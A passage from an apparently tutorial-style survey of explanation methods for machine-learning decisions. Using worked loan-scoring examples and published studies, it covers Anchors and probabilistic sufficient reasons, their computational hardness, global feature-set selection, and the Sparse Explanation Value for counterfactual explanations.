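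Another option is to set preferences in advance. Arenas and colleagues designed a language in which a user defines an order over explanations, and a solver finds one that no other ranks above. A regulator could, for example, require lenders to prefer explanations that use features applicants can change. But if the lender writes the order, the lender still controls which explanation the solver picks.

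Marques-Silva and colleagues also count how often each feature appears across all the explanations. The missed payment appears in both of Ben's explanations, while the short history and the inquiries each appear in one. A feature appears in every explanation exactly when changing it alone could reverse the decision. If changing it alone could reverse the decision, no set of features that omits it is sufficient. Otherwise, the other features are sufficient together, so at least one explanation omits it. Ben can learn from the count that he would have got the loan without the missed payment. He learns less from the counts for his other two problems, which, like SHAP values, rank the features without showing which combinations were enough.

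## Rules that hold with high probability: anchors and their successors

Ann's proved reason needs both a missed payment and a short history only because the lender would approve applicants with a missed payment and no other problem. If she will accept a reason that holds for nearly everyone who fits it, the lender can cite the missed payment alone.

How nearly a reason guarantees the decision is its precision. To measure it, the lender fixes the features in the reason at Ann's values, draws the others at random, and counts how often the decision stays the same. For a model f, a case x and a set of features S, with z standing for a random input:

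precision(S) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on every feature in S )

Suppose each answer is independent and equally likely to be yes or no. With the missed payment fixed, the other three questions have eight possible combinations of answers. The lender approves only when all three answers are no, so the precision is 7/8. The table also gives each rule's coverage, the probability that a random applicant fits it.

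| Rule for Ann | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 9/16 | 1 |
| No high balance | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Few recent inquiries | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Short history | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Missed payment | 7/8 | 1/2 |
| Missed payment and short history | 1 | 1/4 |

If the lender requires a precision of at least 0.85, the missed payment alone is enough, so Ann's explanation needs one condition instead of two and covers twice as many people. Precision resembles the q-consistency of a rule, but q-consistency is a share of recorded cases, while the lender can estimate precision by inventing as many applicants as it likes and running the model on them.

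### The Anchors algorithm

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, built a method on this idea two years after they introduced LIME. An anchor is a rule whose precision is above a chosen threshold, normally 0.95. The method works with any classifier it can run. For Ann, the search goes as follows:

1. Start with an empty rule, which fits everyone.
2. Make four candidate rules, each with one condition that is true of Ann.
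3. For each candidate, generate random applicants who fit it and run the model on them. The share refused is an estimate of the candidate's precision.
4. Keep the most precise candidates, and continue sampling until it is clear whether each one is above or below 0.95. None of Ann's four is above it.
5. Add a second condition to the candidates and repeat. Only the missed payment together with the short history passes.
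6. If several rules pass, return the one with the widest coverage.

The main task is deciding how many applicants to generate for each candidate. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines without wasting coins on the bad ones. The method keeps upper and lower confidence limits for each candidate's precision. In each round, it draws one sample for the leader, which is the candidate with the highest estimated precision, and one for the rival with the highest upper limit. It stops when the rival's upper limit is at most slightly above the leader's lower limit. In Ann's search, "No high balance", with a precision of 3/8, soon drops out, and most of the samples go to the missed payment and the short history.

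The method keeps ten rules at each step, because a search that kept only one couldn't undo an early mistake. It also discards any candidate with less coverage than the best anchor found so far, because adding conditions can't increase coverage. Generating an explanation took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the anchors on three datasets and three kinds of model, using records of people they had not used to train the models or find the rules. Average precision was between 93% and almost 100%, and it fell below the 95% target in two of the nine combinations. Coverage varied much more. For loans from Lending Club, the average anchor applied to 17% to 29% of people, and one rule predicted a bad loan for anyone with a FICO score of 649 or less. For a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, the average anchor applied to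 1.1% of people.

The method doesn't limit the length of an anchor. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) point out that the rule grows until its precision reaches the threshold, which it always can, because a rule that fixes every feature has a precision of 1. Cases close to a model's decision boundary get the longest rules. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000 a year, and his anchor had nine conditions, including his race, sex and country.

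Two anchors can also contradict each other. With a threshold of 0.75, "short history" would be an anchor for refusal and "no missed payment" an anchor for approval. Past applicant 0100 fits both. Ribeiro and colleagues expect such conflicts to be rare at high thresholds and suggest raising the threshold when one occurs.

### Which random applicants?

Precision depends on how the lender draws the random applicants. The next table shows the precision of Ann's missed payment for five ways of drawing the other three answers, with the scorecard and her application unchanged.

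| Source of the other three answers | Precision of "missed payment" |
|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | 0.88 |
| Independent draws, at the rates among the nine past applicants | 0.86 |
| All three copied from one random past applicant | 0.89 |
| All three copied from a past applicant who had a missed payment | 1.00 |
| Independent draws, with each problem in one applicant in five | 0.49 |

In the last row, 51% of applicants with a missed payment have no other problem, so the lender approves them. A missed payment alone passed the 0.85 threshold as a reason for refusal under coin flips, but here its precision is 0.49, slightly worse than a random guess. The two-condition reason has a precision of 1 in every row.

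The third row shows how Anchors samples tabular data, which is to take a whole record and overwrite the features that the rule mentions. This keeps the other features realistic in relation to each other, but not in relation to the rule. All three past applicants with a missed payment also had a high balance, and overwriting breaks that link. The fourth row preserves that link and follows the formula for precision literally, but draws on only three people. A lender that reports a precision should therefore say which population it used, since "88% of people with a missed payment" could describe its real applicants or imaginary ones.

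### Ten conditions for one loan decision

Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, compared anchors with their own rules on credit data and examined two decisions in detail. Their method labels the training records with the model's predictions, then grows a rule that fits the case being explained, starting with the features that SHAP ranks highest.

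| Decision | Method | Conditions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted "bad" | Anchors | 10 | 1.0 | 0.8% |
| | Rival method | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0% |
| Wrongly predicted "good" | Anchors | 4 | 0.9 | 0.7% |
| | Rival method | 1 | 1.0 | 11.4% |

Coverage here is measured only among cases with the predicted label. The first anchor used every feature in the data, including the applicant's sex and type of housing. The rival rule had only two conditions, a loan duration of at least 44 and a loan amount between 6,544 and 7,118.

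Part of the difference probably comes from how the thresholds were chosen. Both anchors cut the loan amount at 4,154.50, which suggests that Anchors was limited to a few fixed ranges, while the rival method could set its limits anywhere. The rival rule also had to exclude only recorded applicants, as a summary-explanation does, whereas an anchor must hold for generated ones too. Narrow limits fitted to records can succeed by luck. The one-condition rule requires an installment between 75.18 and 76.12, and it is hard to see why a lender's model would handle that range differently.

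Two decisions are also too few to judge the methods in general. Across 21 datasets, anchors had the highest coverage of the methods compared, and the rival rules based on SHAP rankings for individual cases had the highest precision where Kozielski and colleagues could compute them. These rules also matched the models' feature rankings much better, but the method had used those rankings to build the rules.

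### Why the search is hard

Adding a feature to a set that guarantees a decision never undoes the guarantee, but adding a feature can lower a rule's precision. For example, Ann does not have a high balance. Adding this fact to her missed payment lowers the precision from 7/8 to 3/4, because it removes the applicants whom the lender would have refused for their balance. A method that drops features one at a time can therefore stop too early, when dropping any single feature takes the precision below the threshold but dropping two together would not.

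Reasons that hold only with high probability are hard to compute even for decision trees. An algorithm can quickly find a reason that guarantees a tree's decision and has no redundant features. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find either a reason with no redundant features or the smallest reason when the required precision is below 1. Exceptions include trees whose branches share few features with the rest of the tree.

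Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, proved that even finding a reason close to the smallest is hard for trees, unless a standard logic problem is far easier than computer scientists believe. Koriche and Bounia summarize the results for trees and neural networks. With d features, no efficient method can guarantee a reason within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above zero. Listing all d features gives a reason at most d times as long as the smallest, and an efficient method can guarantee little improvement on that.

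Neural networks add a second difficulty, because computing a rule's precision exactly requires counting the inputs that lead to each decision. Sampling mostly solves this problem, since about 18,400 runs of the model are enough to estimate one rule's precision to within a percentage point with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of features. The number of possible rules is still enormous, so Anchors relies on a search with no guarantee about the rule's length.

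Allowing a tiny chance of error can make a reason much shorter, even for models that add up points. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, show that a reason with a precision of 0.999999 can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest certain one. Suppose a lender gives 500 points for a bankruptcy and one point for each of 1,000 minor problems, and refuses anyone with 900 or more. For an applicant with all of these problems, the smallest certain reason has 401 features, the bankruptcy and 400 minor problems. But if each minor problem independently has a 50% chance of occurring, a random applicant has about 500 of them, and the chance of fewer than 400 is below one in a hundred million, so the bankruptcy alone is almost certain to be enough. If minor problems tend to occur together instead, many bankrupt applicants might have hardly any and be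 accepted.

For linear models, a relaxed version of the problem has an efficient approximate solution. Koriche and Bounia also mention a method for arbitrary models that works when all inputs are equally likely, though the reasons it produces are longer and less precise.

### Short lists of weights with a guarantee

Koriche and colleagues (2026) return to weights, which can show the direction of an effect as well as its size. In their example, a borrower has an interest rate of 8%, where a low debt ratio takes off 3 percentage points and a short credit history adds 11. A list of the two features wouldn't show that they work in opposite directions.

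Each explanation has at most k nonzero weights, and the contributions must add up exactly to the model's output for the case. For a classifier, an explanation's error is the chance that a random input with the same weighted total gets a different label. Koriche and colleagues proved that minimizing this error for a neural network is at least as hard as any problem in NP^PP, a class that combines search with counting. They therefore minimize an easier quantity they call the fidelity error, which is the average squared gap between the weighted total and the model's output, divided by four.

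The average covers random variations on the case. A setting σ controls how similar they are: each yes-or-no feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)). At σ = 0 this is a coin flip, while at σ = 1 about 27% of the features change. The two errors are related by a bound:

error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

In the proof, a random variation keeps all k features in the explanation with probability at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k, and its weighted total then equals the original's. Each variation that has this total but gets a different label adds a full gap to the fidelity error. So among variations with this total, the share with a different label is at most the fidelity error divided by the probability of having this total.

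Koriche and colleagues explained ten cases from each of 16 datasets, with five weights and σ = 1. On a set of credit card applications, the fidelity error was 0.107. The bound multiplies this by 4.8, so it guarantees only that the error is below about 51%. The measured error was 0.7%, so the explanations were much better than the bound could guarantee.

LIME's error on the same applications was 4.3%. It was higher than the new method's on 15 of the 16 datasets, typically by a factor of 1.3, and equal on the other, though results varied widely from case to case. This is probably because LIME's weights don't have to reproduce the model's output for the case being explained, and they failed to do so in all 160 cases. Koriche and colleagues compared only methods that produce weights, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new method's explanations are better than anchors.

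### One set of features for every applicant

A lender might instead look for a few questions that predict its decisions about everybody. It can score a set of questions by computing its precision for each applicant, using that applicant's own answers, and taking the average. With coin-flip answers, Ann's lender gets these figures:

| Questions in the set | Precision for Ann | Average over all applicants |
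|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Missed payment | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Missed payment, balance | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Missed payment, history | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Missed payment, history, balance | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| All four | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding the balance question lowers Ann's precision but raises the average probability that two random members of a group get the same decision. If a share p of the group is refused, this probability is p² + (1 − p)². Among people with a missed payment, p is 7/8 and the probability is 0.78. The balance question splits them into two halves. Everyone in one half is refused, so the probability there is 1. In the other half, p is 3/4 and the probability is 0.63. The average is 0.81. Splitting a group can never lower this average, because p² + (1 − p)² curves upwards.

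Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, proved that for any model or distribution, the average never falls as features are added. Dropping features one at a time is therefore again guaranteed to end with a set that has no redundant features. This takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features, and for any model that runs quickly, including neural networks, if the random applicants come from a fixed list of records. Finding such a set for a single case is still hard in both settings.

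When features are independent, a question also raises the average at least as much when added to a larger set as when added to a smaller one. The inquiries question adds 0.8 percentage points on its own, 1.6 after missed payments, 3.1 after missed payments and history, and 6.3 as the last of the four. Bassan and colleagues used this property to show that, for a fixed dataset, adding the best feature at each step gives a set within a constant factor of the smallest. For a single case, they proved that no efficient method can guarantee any bounded factor, even when the dataset contains just one record.

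Koriche and Bounia object that a fixed list of records covers a negligible fraction of the possible inputs, so a set of features chosen using those records may not reflect how the model works. Step-by-step selection also has trouble when a feature's gain grows as others are added, because useful features can look useless at first. If a model refuses people who answer yes to exactly one of two questions, neither question helps until the other is in the set.

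Their own method looks for such combinations directly. It codes the two decisions as +1 and −1 and writes the model as a weighted sum of products of features, called a Fourier expansion. The average precision of a set of features is (1 + W)/2, where W is the sum of the squared weights on products that use only features in the set. The method estimates the large weights by running the model on chosen inputs, discards features with little influence, and tries every set of up to k features from the rest. Koriche and Bounia proved that, with high probability, the average precision of the result is within a chosen ε of the best possible. The running time is polynomial in the number of features but grows exponentially with k, and the proof assumes the features are independent.

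On an artificial model designed to mislead step-by-step selection, that method usually picked a distracting feature and stopped, while the new method found the right set in all 40 runs. The advantage was much smaller on neural networks trained on nine real datasets. There the new method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, against 211 for step-by-step selection, but neither was ever more than 0.018 below the best average. On the five datasets reported in most detail, the new method took between 4 and 41 minutes to search for five features, while step-by-step selection took a fraction of a second. The theorem explains little of this accuracy, because Koriche and Bounia set ε to 0.35, even though an empty set already has an average precision of at least 0.5, and used a hundredth of the samples that the proof requires.

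For a model trained on German credit data, the best three questions were whether the applicant had no checking account, whether the loan ran for more than 18 months, and whether savings were below 100. Their average precision was 0.75, and the best five questions reached only 0.78. Precision for individual people can also differ greatly from the average. For Ann's lender, no pair of questions has higher average precision than missed payments and length of history. Ann's answers to these questions fully determine her decision, but for someone with a short history and no missed payments, the decision is still equally likely to go either way.

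## Counting the features that would reverse a decision: the Sparse Explanation Value

Anchors and abductive explanations list facts that were enough for a refusal. Ann may care more about what would have reversed it. A counterfactual explanation shows this, but one decision usually has many of them, and some involve small changes to dozens of features. The Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024 to measure decision sparsity, narrows the choice by comparing the case with a typical case of the opposite class, called the reference. The SEV is the number of features that must switch to the reference's values before the decision changes.

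### Swapping Ann's answers

Suppose the reference for Ann is past applicant 0000, who had none of the four problems. Ann differs from this applicant on only two questions, so mixing their answers gives four possible applicants.

| Missed payment | Short history | Applicant | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's answer | Ann's answer | 1100 | 5 | Refused |
| Ann's answer | Reference's answer | 1000 | 3 | Approved |
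| Reference's answer | Ann's answer | 0100 | 2 | Approved |
| Reference's answer | Reference's answer | 0000 | 0 | Approved |

SEV-minus starts from Ann and moves toward the reference. It is the smallest number of swaps that gets her the loan, which is 1, through either the missed payment or the short history. SEV-plus starts from the reference and moves toward Ann. It is the smallest number of her answers that would get applicant 0000 refused, which is 2, because neither problem is enough alone. For a model f, a case x and a reference r:

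- SEV-minus is the size of the smallest set S for which f(x with the features in S set to r's values) = f(r)
- SEV-plus is the size of the smallest set S for which f(r with the features in S set to x's values) = f(x)

Ann's SEV-plus explanation is the same as her abductive explanation. If a set of facts guarantees refusal whatever the other answers are, it also guarantees refusal when those answers take the reference values. SEV-plus is therefore never larger than the smallest abductive explanation, but it can be smaller because it tests only the reference values.

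Ben, who also has many recent inquiries, got the same refusal notice as Ann. His SEV-minus is 1 too, but only swapping the missed payment would reverse his refusal. The number alone isn't an explanation, so an applicant needs to see which swaps would reverse the decision.

For a lender that scores applicants by adding up points, SEV-minus extends the CFPB's method of comparing an applicant with people who passed. The lender ranks the applicant's differences from the reference, then counts how many it takes to bring the score below the threshold.

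A restricted version of SEV-minus leaves out features that an applicant can't change, such as age, or that a lender shouldn't offer as reasons. If Ann's lender rules out missed payments because nobody can undo them, her value is still 1, because a longer history alone would reverse the decision. Ben's rises to 2, because he would need both a longer history and fewer inquiries. Some cases have no restricted explanation. If the lender refused people at 3 points, a missed payment would be enough for refusal, so no other change could help either of them.

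### Searching the hypercube

The algorithm tries swapping each feature on its own, then every pair of features, then every set of three, and so on, and stops at the first combination that reverses the decision. This always finds the smallest number of swaps, and it works for any model that the lender can run.

The search takes longer when more features must be swapped to reverse the decision. The 23 features in the FICO data give 23 single swaps, 253 pairs, 1,771 triples and 8,855 sets of four. Sun and colleagues timed the search on boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The median time was under 0.03 seconds on five of their six datasets but 0.16 seconds on FICO, where SEV-minus averaged 3.6. Even with the search limited to six swaps, more than a third of the FICO explanations took over a second, and the slowest took 69 seconds.

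Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a faster search that may not find the smallest set. It starts with the swaps that lower the model's score the most and expands the most promising combinations. They needed a search like this for a model that predicts people's ages from which of 10,822 Facebook pages they liked, because there are more than 58 million pairs of pages alone.

### Important features that can't change the decision

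Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features where changing all of them to their reference values reverses the decision, but changing only some does not. SEV-minus is the size of the smallest such set. They use the definition to show that a feature can strongly affect a model's score without affecting its decision.

In their example, a system adds up A + B + 10AC + 10BC, where each letter is 1 or 0, and outputs yes if the total is at least 1. A case with all three features scores 22. SHAP assigns 10 points to C and 6 each to A and B, which ranks C as the most important, but removing C can never change a decision. C adds nothing unless A or B is present, and then the total is already at least 1. Reversing the yes for this case requires removing both A and B, so SEV-minus is 2 when the reference has none of the three features.

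SHAP's weights can also hide differences between real refusals. SHAP ranked the same features highest for the Lending Club applicant with six counterfactual explanations and another applicant with fifteen, but the only explanation they shared was that the loan was too large. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also used the second applicant's loan to reproduce their "or" and "and" systems with real data. When only the loan amount and income could change, changing either was enough to reverse the refusal. With a threshold 2.5 percentage points stricter, both had to change, but SHAP's weights stayed the same.

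### How many features ordinary models need

Sun and colleagues first measured SEV for models not designed to have short explanations. For the reference, they used the average of each numeric feature and the most common value of each other feature. They trained two kinds of logistic regression, a neural network and boosted trees on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. SEV-plus averaged between 1.00 and 1.10, and SEV-minus between 1.29 and 1.74, although three of the four models used up to 20 features.

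Other datasets gave a less tidy picture. These are the averages for boosted trees:

| Dataset | Prediction | Features | SEV-plus | SEV-minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | High credit risk | 20 | 1.10 | 1.58 |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 7 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 14 | 2.66 | 1.21 |
| MIMIC-III | Death in hospital after intensive care | 14 | 5.26 | 1.19 |
| FICO | Default | 23 | 1.00 | 3.58 |

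For intensive care patients, one swap was usually enough to remove a prediction of death, but it took more than five to make the model predict death for an average patient. The pattern was reversed for FICO borrowers, probably because the two references are at different distances from the threshold. Most patients survive, so the average patient is far from a prediction of death, while about half of the FICO borrowers defaulted, so the average borrower is a borderline case. A SEV-plus of 1 may therefore mean only that the reference was already close to being refused.

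This can produce strange reasons. One 20-year-old in the German data asked for a loan of 585 marks, while the reference amount was about 2,985. The SEV-plus explanation for the high-risk prediction is the loan amount. The explanation is true of the model, since lowering the reference's loan to 585 marks changes the prediction, but few people would accept a smaller loan as a reason for refusal.

### Comparison with LIME-C, SHAP-C and DiCE

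LIME-C and SHAP-C turn lists of feature weights into counterfactual explanations by switching features to their reference values, in order of weight, until the decision changes. For boosted trees on COMPAS, both had to switch about half of the seven features on average. SEV-minus is by definition the smallest number of switches that changes the decision, so neither method could have used fewer. Going by weight switched roughly two more features than necessary.

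DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) is a more serious rival because it can change a feature to any value and might find a single change that SEV misses. On COMPAS, however, it needed more changes than SEV-minus, and some of them were absurd. The model predicted that a 23-year-old man with one juvenile crime would reoffend. According to DiCE, the prediction would have been favorable if he had committed five. For a 19-year-old, DiCE raised juvenile crimes from three to seven and juvenile misdemeanors from two to eleven. SEV-minus reversed the first prediction by lowering prior crimes from two to one. It reversed the second by lowering either prior crimes from three to one or juvenile misdemeanors from two to zero.

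Sun and colleagues call DiCE's suggestions nonsensical. They are nonsensical as advice, but they correctly show that the model lowers its prediction when the number of juvenile crimes rises. The model's developers would want to know about this fault. Comparing against a sensible reference produces sensible explanations partly because it never tests such changes.

### Choosing the reference

With the method that Sun and colleagues use, Ann's reference would be 0001 instead of 0000, because three of the five approved applicants had many recent inquiries and the most common answers are therefore those of 0001. Her SEV-minus would still be 1, but her SEV-plus would drop from 2 to 1, because adding a missed payment to 0001 is enough for a refusal.

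A reference closer to the threshold tends to lower SEV-plus and raise SEV-minus. If the lender compared Ben with an approved applicant who had a missed payment and no other problem, Ben would need two swaps instead of one. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) measured the effect on the FICO data in *Improving Decision Sparsity*. When they moved the reference closer to the threshold of a logistic regression, average SEV-minus rose from 2.76 to 4.95, and about a third of the cases needed six or more swaps.

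A lender could keep SEV-minus low by choosing a reference far from the threshold, but the explanations would then involve enormous changes. Sun, Wang and Rudin give the example of a 21-year-old with three years of credit history who might be told that fifteen years would have been enough. This changes only one feature, but the history would have had to begin at age six. They therefore want the reference to be close to the case and the explanation to be credible, meaning it describes someone who could plausibly belong to the approved group. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) lists similar requirements for counterfactual explanations in general and notes that choosing a method involves trade-offs among them.

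The choice of reference can also change the reason an applicant is given. With averages as the reference, the first Lending Club applicant could have reversed the refusal just by asking for a smaller loan. Fernández-Loría and colleagues then replaced the averages with the values they would expect from similar approved applicants. The loan was then only $123 above the reference, but the income was $32,568 below it instead of $9,065, and income became the only explanation. The researchers suggest that averages may suit an investor who wants to know what is unusual about a loan, while a comparison with similar approved applicants is more useful to the person who was refused.

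### Cluster, flexible and tree-based references

Sun, Wang and Rudin propose three ways to choose better references.

Cluster-based SEV groups similar approved cases, uses the center of each group as a reference, and compares each refused applicant with the nearest center. An expert can check the short list of centers before the lender explains any decisions. For a logistic regression on Adult, the largest change to a numeric feature typically fell from 22.6 standard deviations to 2.9, while the average number of swaps rose only from 1.18 to 1.34. For boosted trees on FICO, the changes became smaller and fewer, with average SEV-minus falling from 3.58 to 2.06.

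Flexible SEV moves the reference slightly away from the threshold. For each feature, it tries values within a set number of percentiles of the original and keeps the one with the lowest predicted risk. For boosted trees that predicted whether people would share a news headline, letting values move by up to 20 percentiles cut the average SEV from 1.76 to 1.53, but on FICO it made little difference.

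For decision trees, tree-based SEV uses every approval endpoint as a reference and finds the one the applicant could reach by changing the fewest features. To save time, it records in advance which routes lead from each branching point to an approval. If the other branch at any point on the applicant's path leads directly to an approval, one change is enough. Because these endpoints cover every way to be approved, the result is the minimum number of changes needed, whatever the new values are.

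An applicant in the FICO data shows how much the explanations can vary. A dash means that the feature stays the same.

| | External risk estimate | Satisfactory accounts | Revolving burden | Accounts never delinquent | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 69 | 10 | 117% | 90% | |
| One average reference | 72.65 | 21.47 | 22.39% | – | 3 |
| Cluster-based | 81 | 26 | 12% | – | 3 |
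| Flexible | 78 | – | 9% | – | 2 |
| Tree-based | – | – | – | 100% | 1 |

The flexible reference removes one feature but requires larger changes to the other two. The tree-based explanation is the shortest, but its method works only for decision trees, so it may well explain a different model from the one in the other rows. In that case, the drop to one feature would not be due to the reference alone.

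Short explanations from trees can also be odd. Sun, Wang and Rudin prove that if every approving endpoint contains at least a certain share of the approved cases, the region where the explanation lands does too. But an endpoint usually depends on only a few features, and the guarantee doesn't cover the rest. It also doesn't ensure that the tree is sensible. In their illustration, a patient could avoid a prediction of stroke by developing hyperlipidemia, or high blood fats.

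### How SEV compares on credibility and size

Sun, Wang and Rudin also compared SEV with DiCE and three other counterfactual methods, using logistic regression on seven datasets. SEV-minus with one average reference changed fewer features than any other method on all seven, and DiCE came second. The difference was largest for intensive care patients, where DiCE changed 6.5 features on average and SEV 1.2. They acknowledge that the comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the other methods weren't designed to minimize the number of features. A method by Wachter and colleagues, for example, minimizes the overall change. On the Adult dataset it changed six features, but by only about a hundredth of a standard deviation.

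They also conclude that SEV explanations, especially the cluster-based ones, are more credible than those of the other methods. Their figures only partly support this. The cluster-based explanations were more typical of the approved group than DiCE's on all six datasets with results, but less typical than Wachter's on Adult, FICO and German Credit. Some figures may contain copying errors, since the credibility scores of DiCE and single-reference SEV on Adult are identical to two decimal places.

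SEV's developers ran these experiments themselves. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) built an independent benchmark with 14 counterfactual methods and 18 datasets, including FICO, German Credit and Lending Club. They note that earlier studies' rankings are hard to compare because the studies used different data splits, models and measures. DiCE and CEGP changed the fewest features, and no method was best on every measure. Like SEV, CEGP moves a case toward a typical example of the other class. The benchmark did not include SEV, but DiCE's good result suggests that it was a reasonable baseline for SEV to beat.

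### Training a model to have short explanations

If a decision has no short explanation, a lender can retrain the model so that more decisions do. Past applicant 1110 has 7 points. With 0000 as the reference, the best single swap removes the missed payment and leaves 4 points, which is still a refusal. A method called All-Opt gives the model a penalty for cases like this during training. For each refused case, it tries every single swap and keeps the lowest resulting risk. The version for SEV-minus is:

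penalty = average over refused cases of max(lowest risk after one swap, T)

Here T is the threshold for refusal, usually 0.5. Once one swap brings a case below the threshold, lowering its risk further doesn't reduce the penalty. Unlike the number of swaps, the penalty changes gradually as the model's weights change, so standard training methods can minimize it. The full objective is the sum of the usual prediction error, this penalty, and a third term that discourages the model from refusing the reference. Without that third term, a model could reduce SEV-plus to zero by refusing the reference. Training a neural network this way took roughly two to three times as long as usual.

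For linear models, Sun and colleagues found a formula for SEV-plus. Let g be the reference's score relative to the threshold and βⱼ the weight of feature j. Changing feature j alone gets the reference refused only if it moves by more than |g/βⱼ| in the risky direction. The refused cases with a SEV-plus of k, for any k of 2 or more, fill a region whose volume is:

Vₖ = cₖ × |g/β₁| × |g/β₂| × … × |g/βₚ|

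The constant cₖ doesn't depend on the weights. (The published proof understates the total volume for three or more features because it leaves out cases that are safer than the reference on some feature. The formula still holds with a larger constant.) A method called Vol-Opt trains the model to make this product small, assuming that cases are spread evenly over the space.

Halving the reference's distance from the threshold halves every factor in the formula, so with ten features the volume falls by a factor of 1,024. A model can therefore get a low SEV-plus by only just approving the typical person, but the FICO experiment showed that a reference near the threshold tends to raise SEV-minus. Sun and colleagues generally report only the measure that they trained each model to lower, so it is unclear how often lowering one measure raised the other.

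Their results for Adult show that a model doesn't need to be sparse for its decisions to have sparse explanations. A logistic regression with 88% of its weights at zero had an average SEV-plus of 1.95. After training with All-Opt or Vol-Opt, the average was 1.00, and none of the weights were zero. (An appendix gives 1.10 for All-Opt, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

For decision trees, Sun, Wang and Rudin use a search instead of a penalty. An existing program, TreeFARMS, lists every small tree whose accuracy is close to the best possible. They calculate the average SEV of each listed tree and choose the tree with the lowest average. This gave an average SEV of 1.00 on all seven datasets. Ordinary tree-building methods were already close, with averages between 1.00 and 1.27 except for one average of 1.80 on FICO.

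### Does accuracy suffer?

Sun and colleagues say they can reduce SEV without losing accuracy. Their appendix gives accuracy on new cases before and after training with the SEV-minus penalty.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | SEV-minus before | SEV-minus after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, logistic regression | 73% | 75% | 1.75 | 1.04 |
| MIMIC-III, logistic regression | 89% | 89% | 1.16 | 1.06 |
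| Adult, logistic regression | 85% | 84% | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 68% | 65% | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| FICO, logistic regression | 71% | 68% | 2.76 | 1.14 |
| FICO, boosted trees | 73% | 69% | 3.58 | 1.84 |
| FICO, neural network | 72% | 67% | 2.83 | 1.52 |
| Diabetes readmissions, logistic regression | 62% | 56% | 1.53 | 1.00 |

The claim holds for the first three rows, where SEV-minus had little room to fall in two cases. It doesn't hold for FICO, where shorter explanations would have been most useful. Guessing would be right about half the time on those data, so the neural network lost 5 of its 22 percentage points of advantage over guessing. (The appendix also has results for a neural network and boosted trees on the diabetes data, but they repeat the FICO figures exactly and are probably a mistake.)

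In the later paper, Sun, Wang and Rudin trained for accuracy alone for longer before adding the penalty, and got better results on some of the same data. On FICO, accuracy stayed between 70% and 72% while average SEV-minus fell to between 1.10 and 1.28, and logistic regression lost no accuracy on the diabetes data. But on the news headlines, accuracy fell from 81% to 76% for boosted trees and from 81% to 77% for a neural network. The tree search usually reduced accuracy only slightly, though on Adult the chosen tree was right 82% of the time, compared with 84% for the best ordinary trees and 87% for boosted trees.

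The loss therefore ranges from zero to about six percentage points, and a lender would have to measure it on its own data. Retraining also changes some decisions. Some applicants would get a shorter reason for the same refusal, but others might be refused only because the model was retrained.

### Features that nobody can change

Sun and colleagues tested the restricted version on COMPAS by excluding age and sex. For 34% of the people predicted to reoffend, no combination of changes to the other features reversed the prediction. After training with a restricted form of All-Opt, that share fell to 3% and the average restricted SEV fell from 3.20 to 1.28, while accuracy fell from 68% to 65%.

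Most of that fall comes from people who previously had no explanation. Sun and colleagues count each of them as needing all seven of the model's features. Without them, the average is about 1.2 before training and 1.1 after. The training mainly gave more people an explanation and did little to shorten existing ones.

For almost everyone, the new explanation was the number of prior crimes. Sun and colleagues call this more actionable than age or sex, but nobody can reduce their number of past crimes either. They suggest counting only crimes from the last five years, so that a person could lower the number by committing no more crimes.

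They concede that features may affect each other, which makes some swaps impossible. One FICO applicant had six credit inquiries in the last six months, and also six excluding the last week. The SEV-minus explanation reduces the first number to the reference value of 0.6 but leaves the second at six, so it describes someone with more inquiries in part of the period than in the whole period. For another applicant, the explanation changes both numbers and counts them as two features, although they measure nearly the same thing. A lender could require linked features to change together, but it would have to know which ones are linked and how.

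They also warn that restrictions can hide bias. Suppose a model refuses a young applicant because of their age and a missed payment, and changing either would reverse the decision. With age excluded, the explanation mentions only the missed payment. That is reasonable advice, because the applicant could only have changed the payment, but it hides that the lender would have approved an older person with the same record. In the United States, it could also break the rule that a refusal notice must include every principal reason. A lender could use the restricted version to advise applicants, but an auditor looking for discrimination would need the unrestricted one.

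## Choosing a few words or pixels as the reason

The meaning of a word or pixel depends on its context, whereas a missed payment counts against a loan applicant by itself. "Cold" is a complaint about soup but praise for beer, and a single gray pixel means almost nothing. An explanation of how a model classified a text or an image therefore has to pick out a combination of words or pixels. Researchers test a combination by hiding the rest of the input, which can leave a film review with ten words and two hundred blanks. The model's training data usually contained nothing like this, so its response can be hard to interpret.

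### Masking words one at a time

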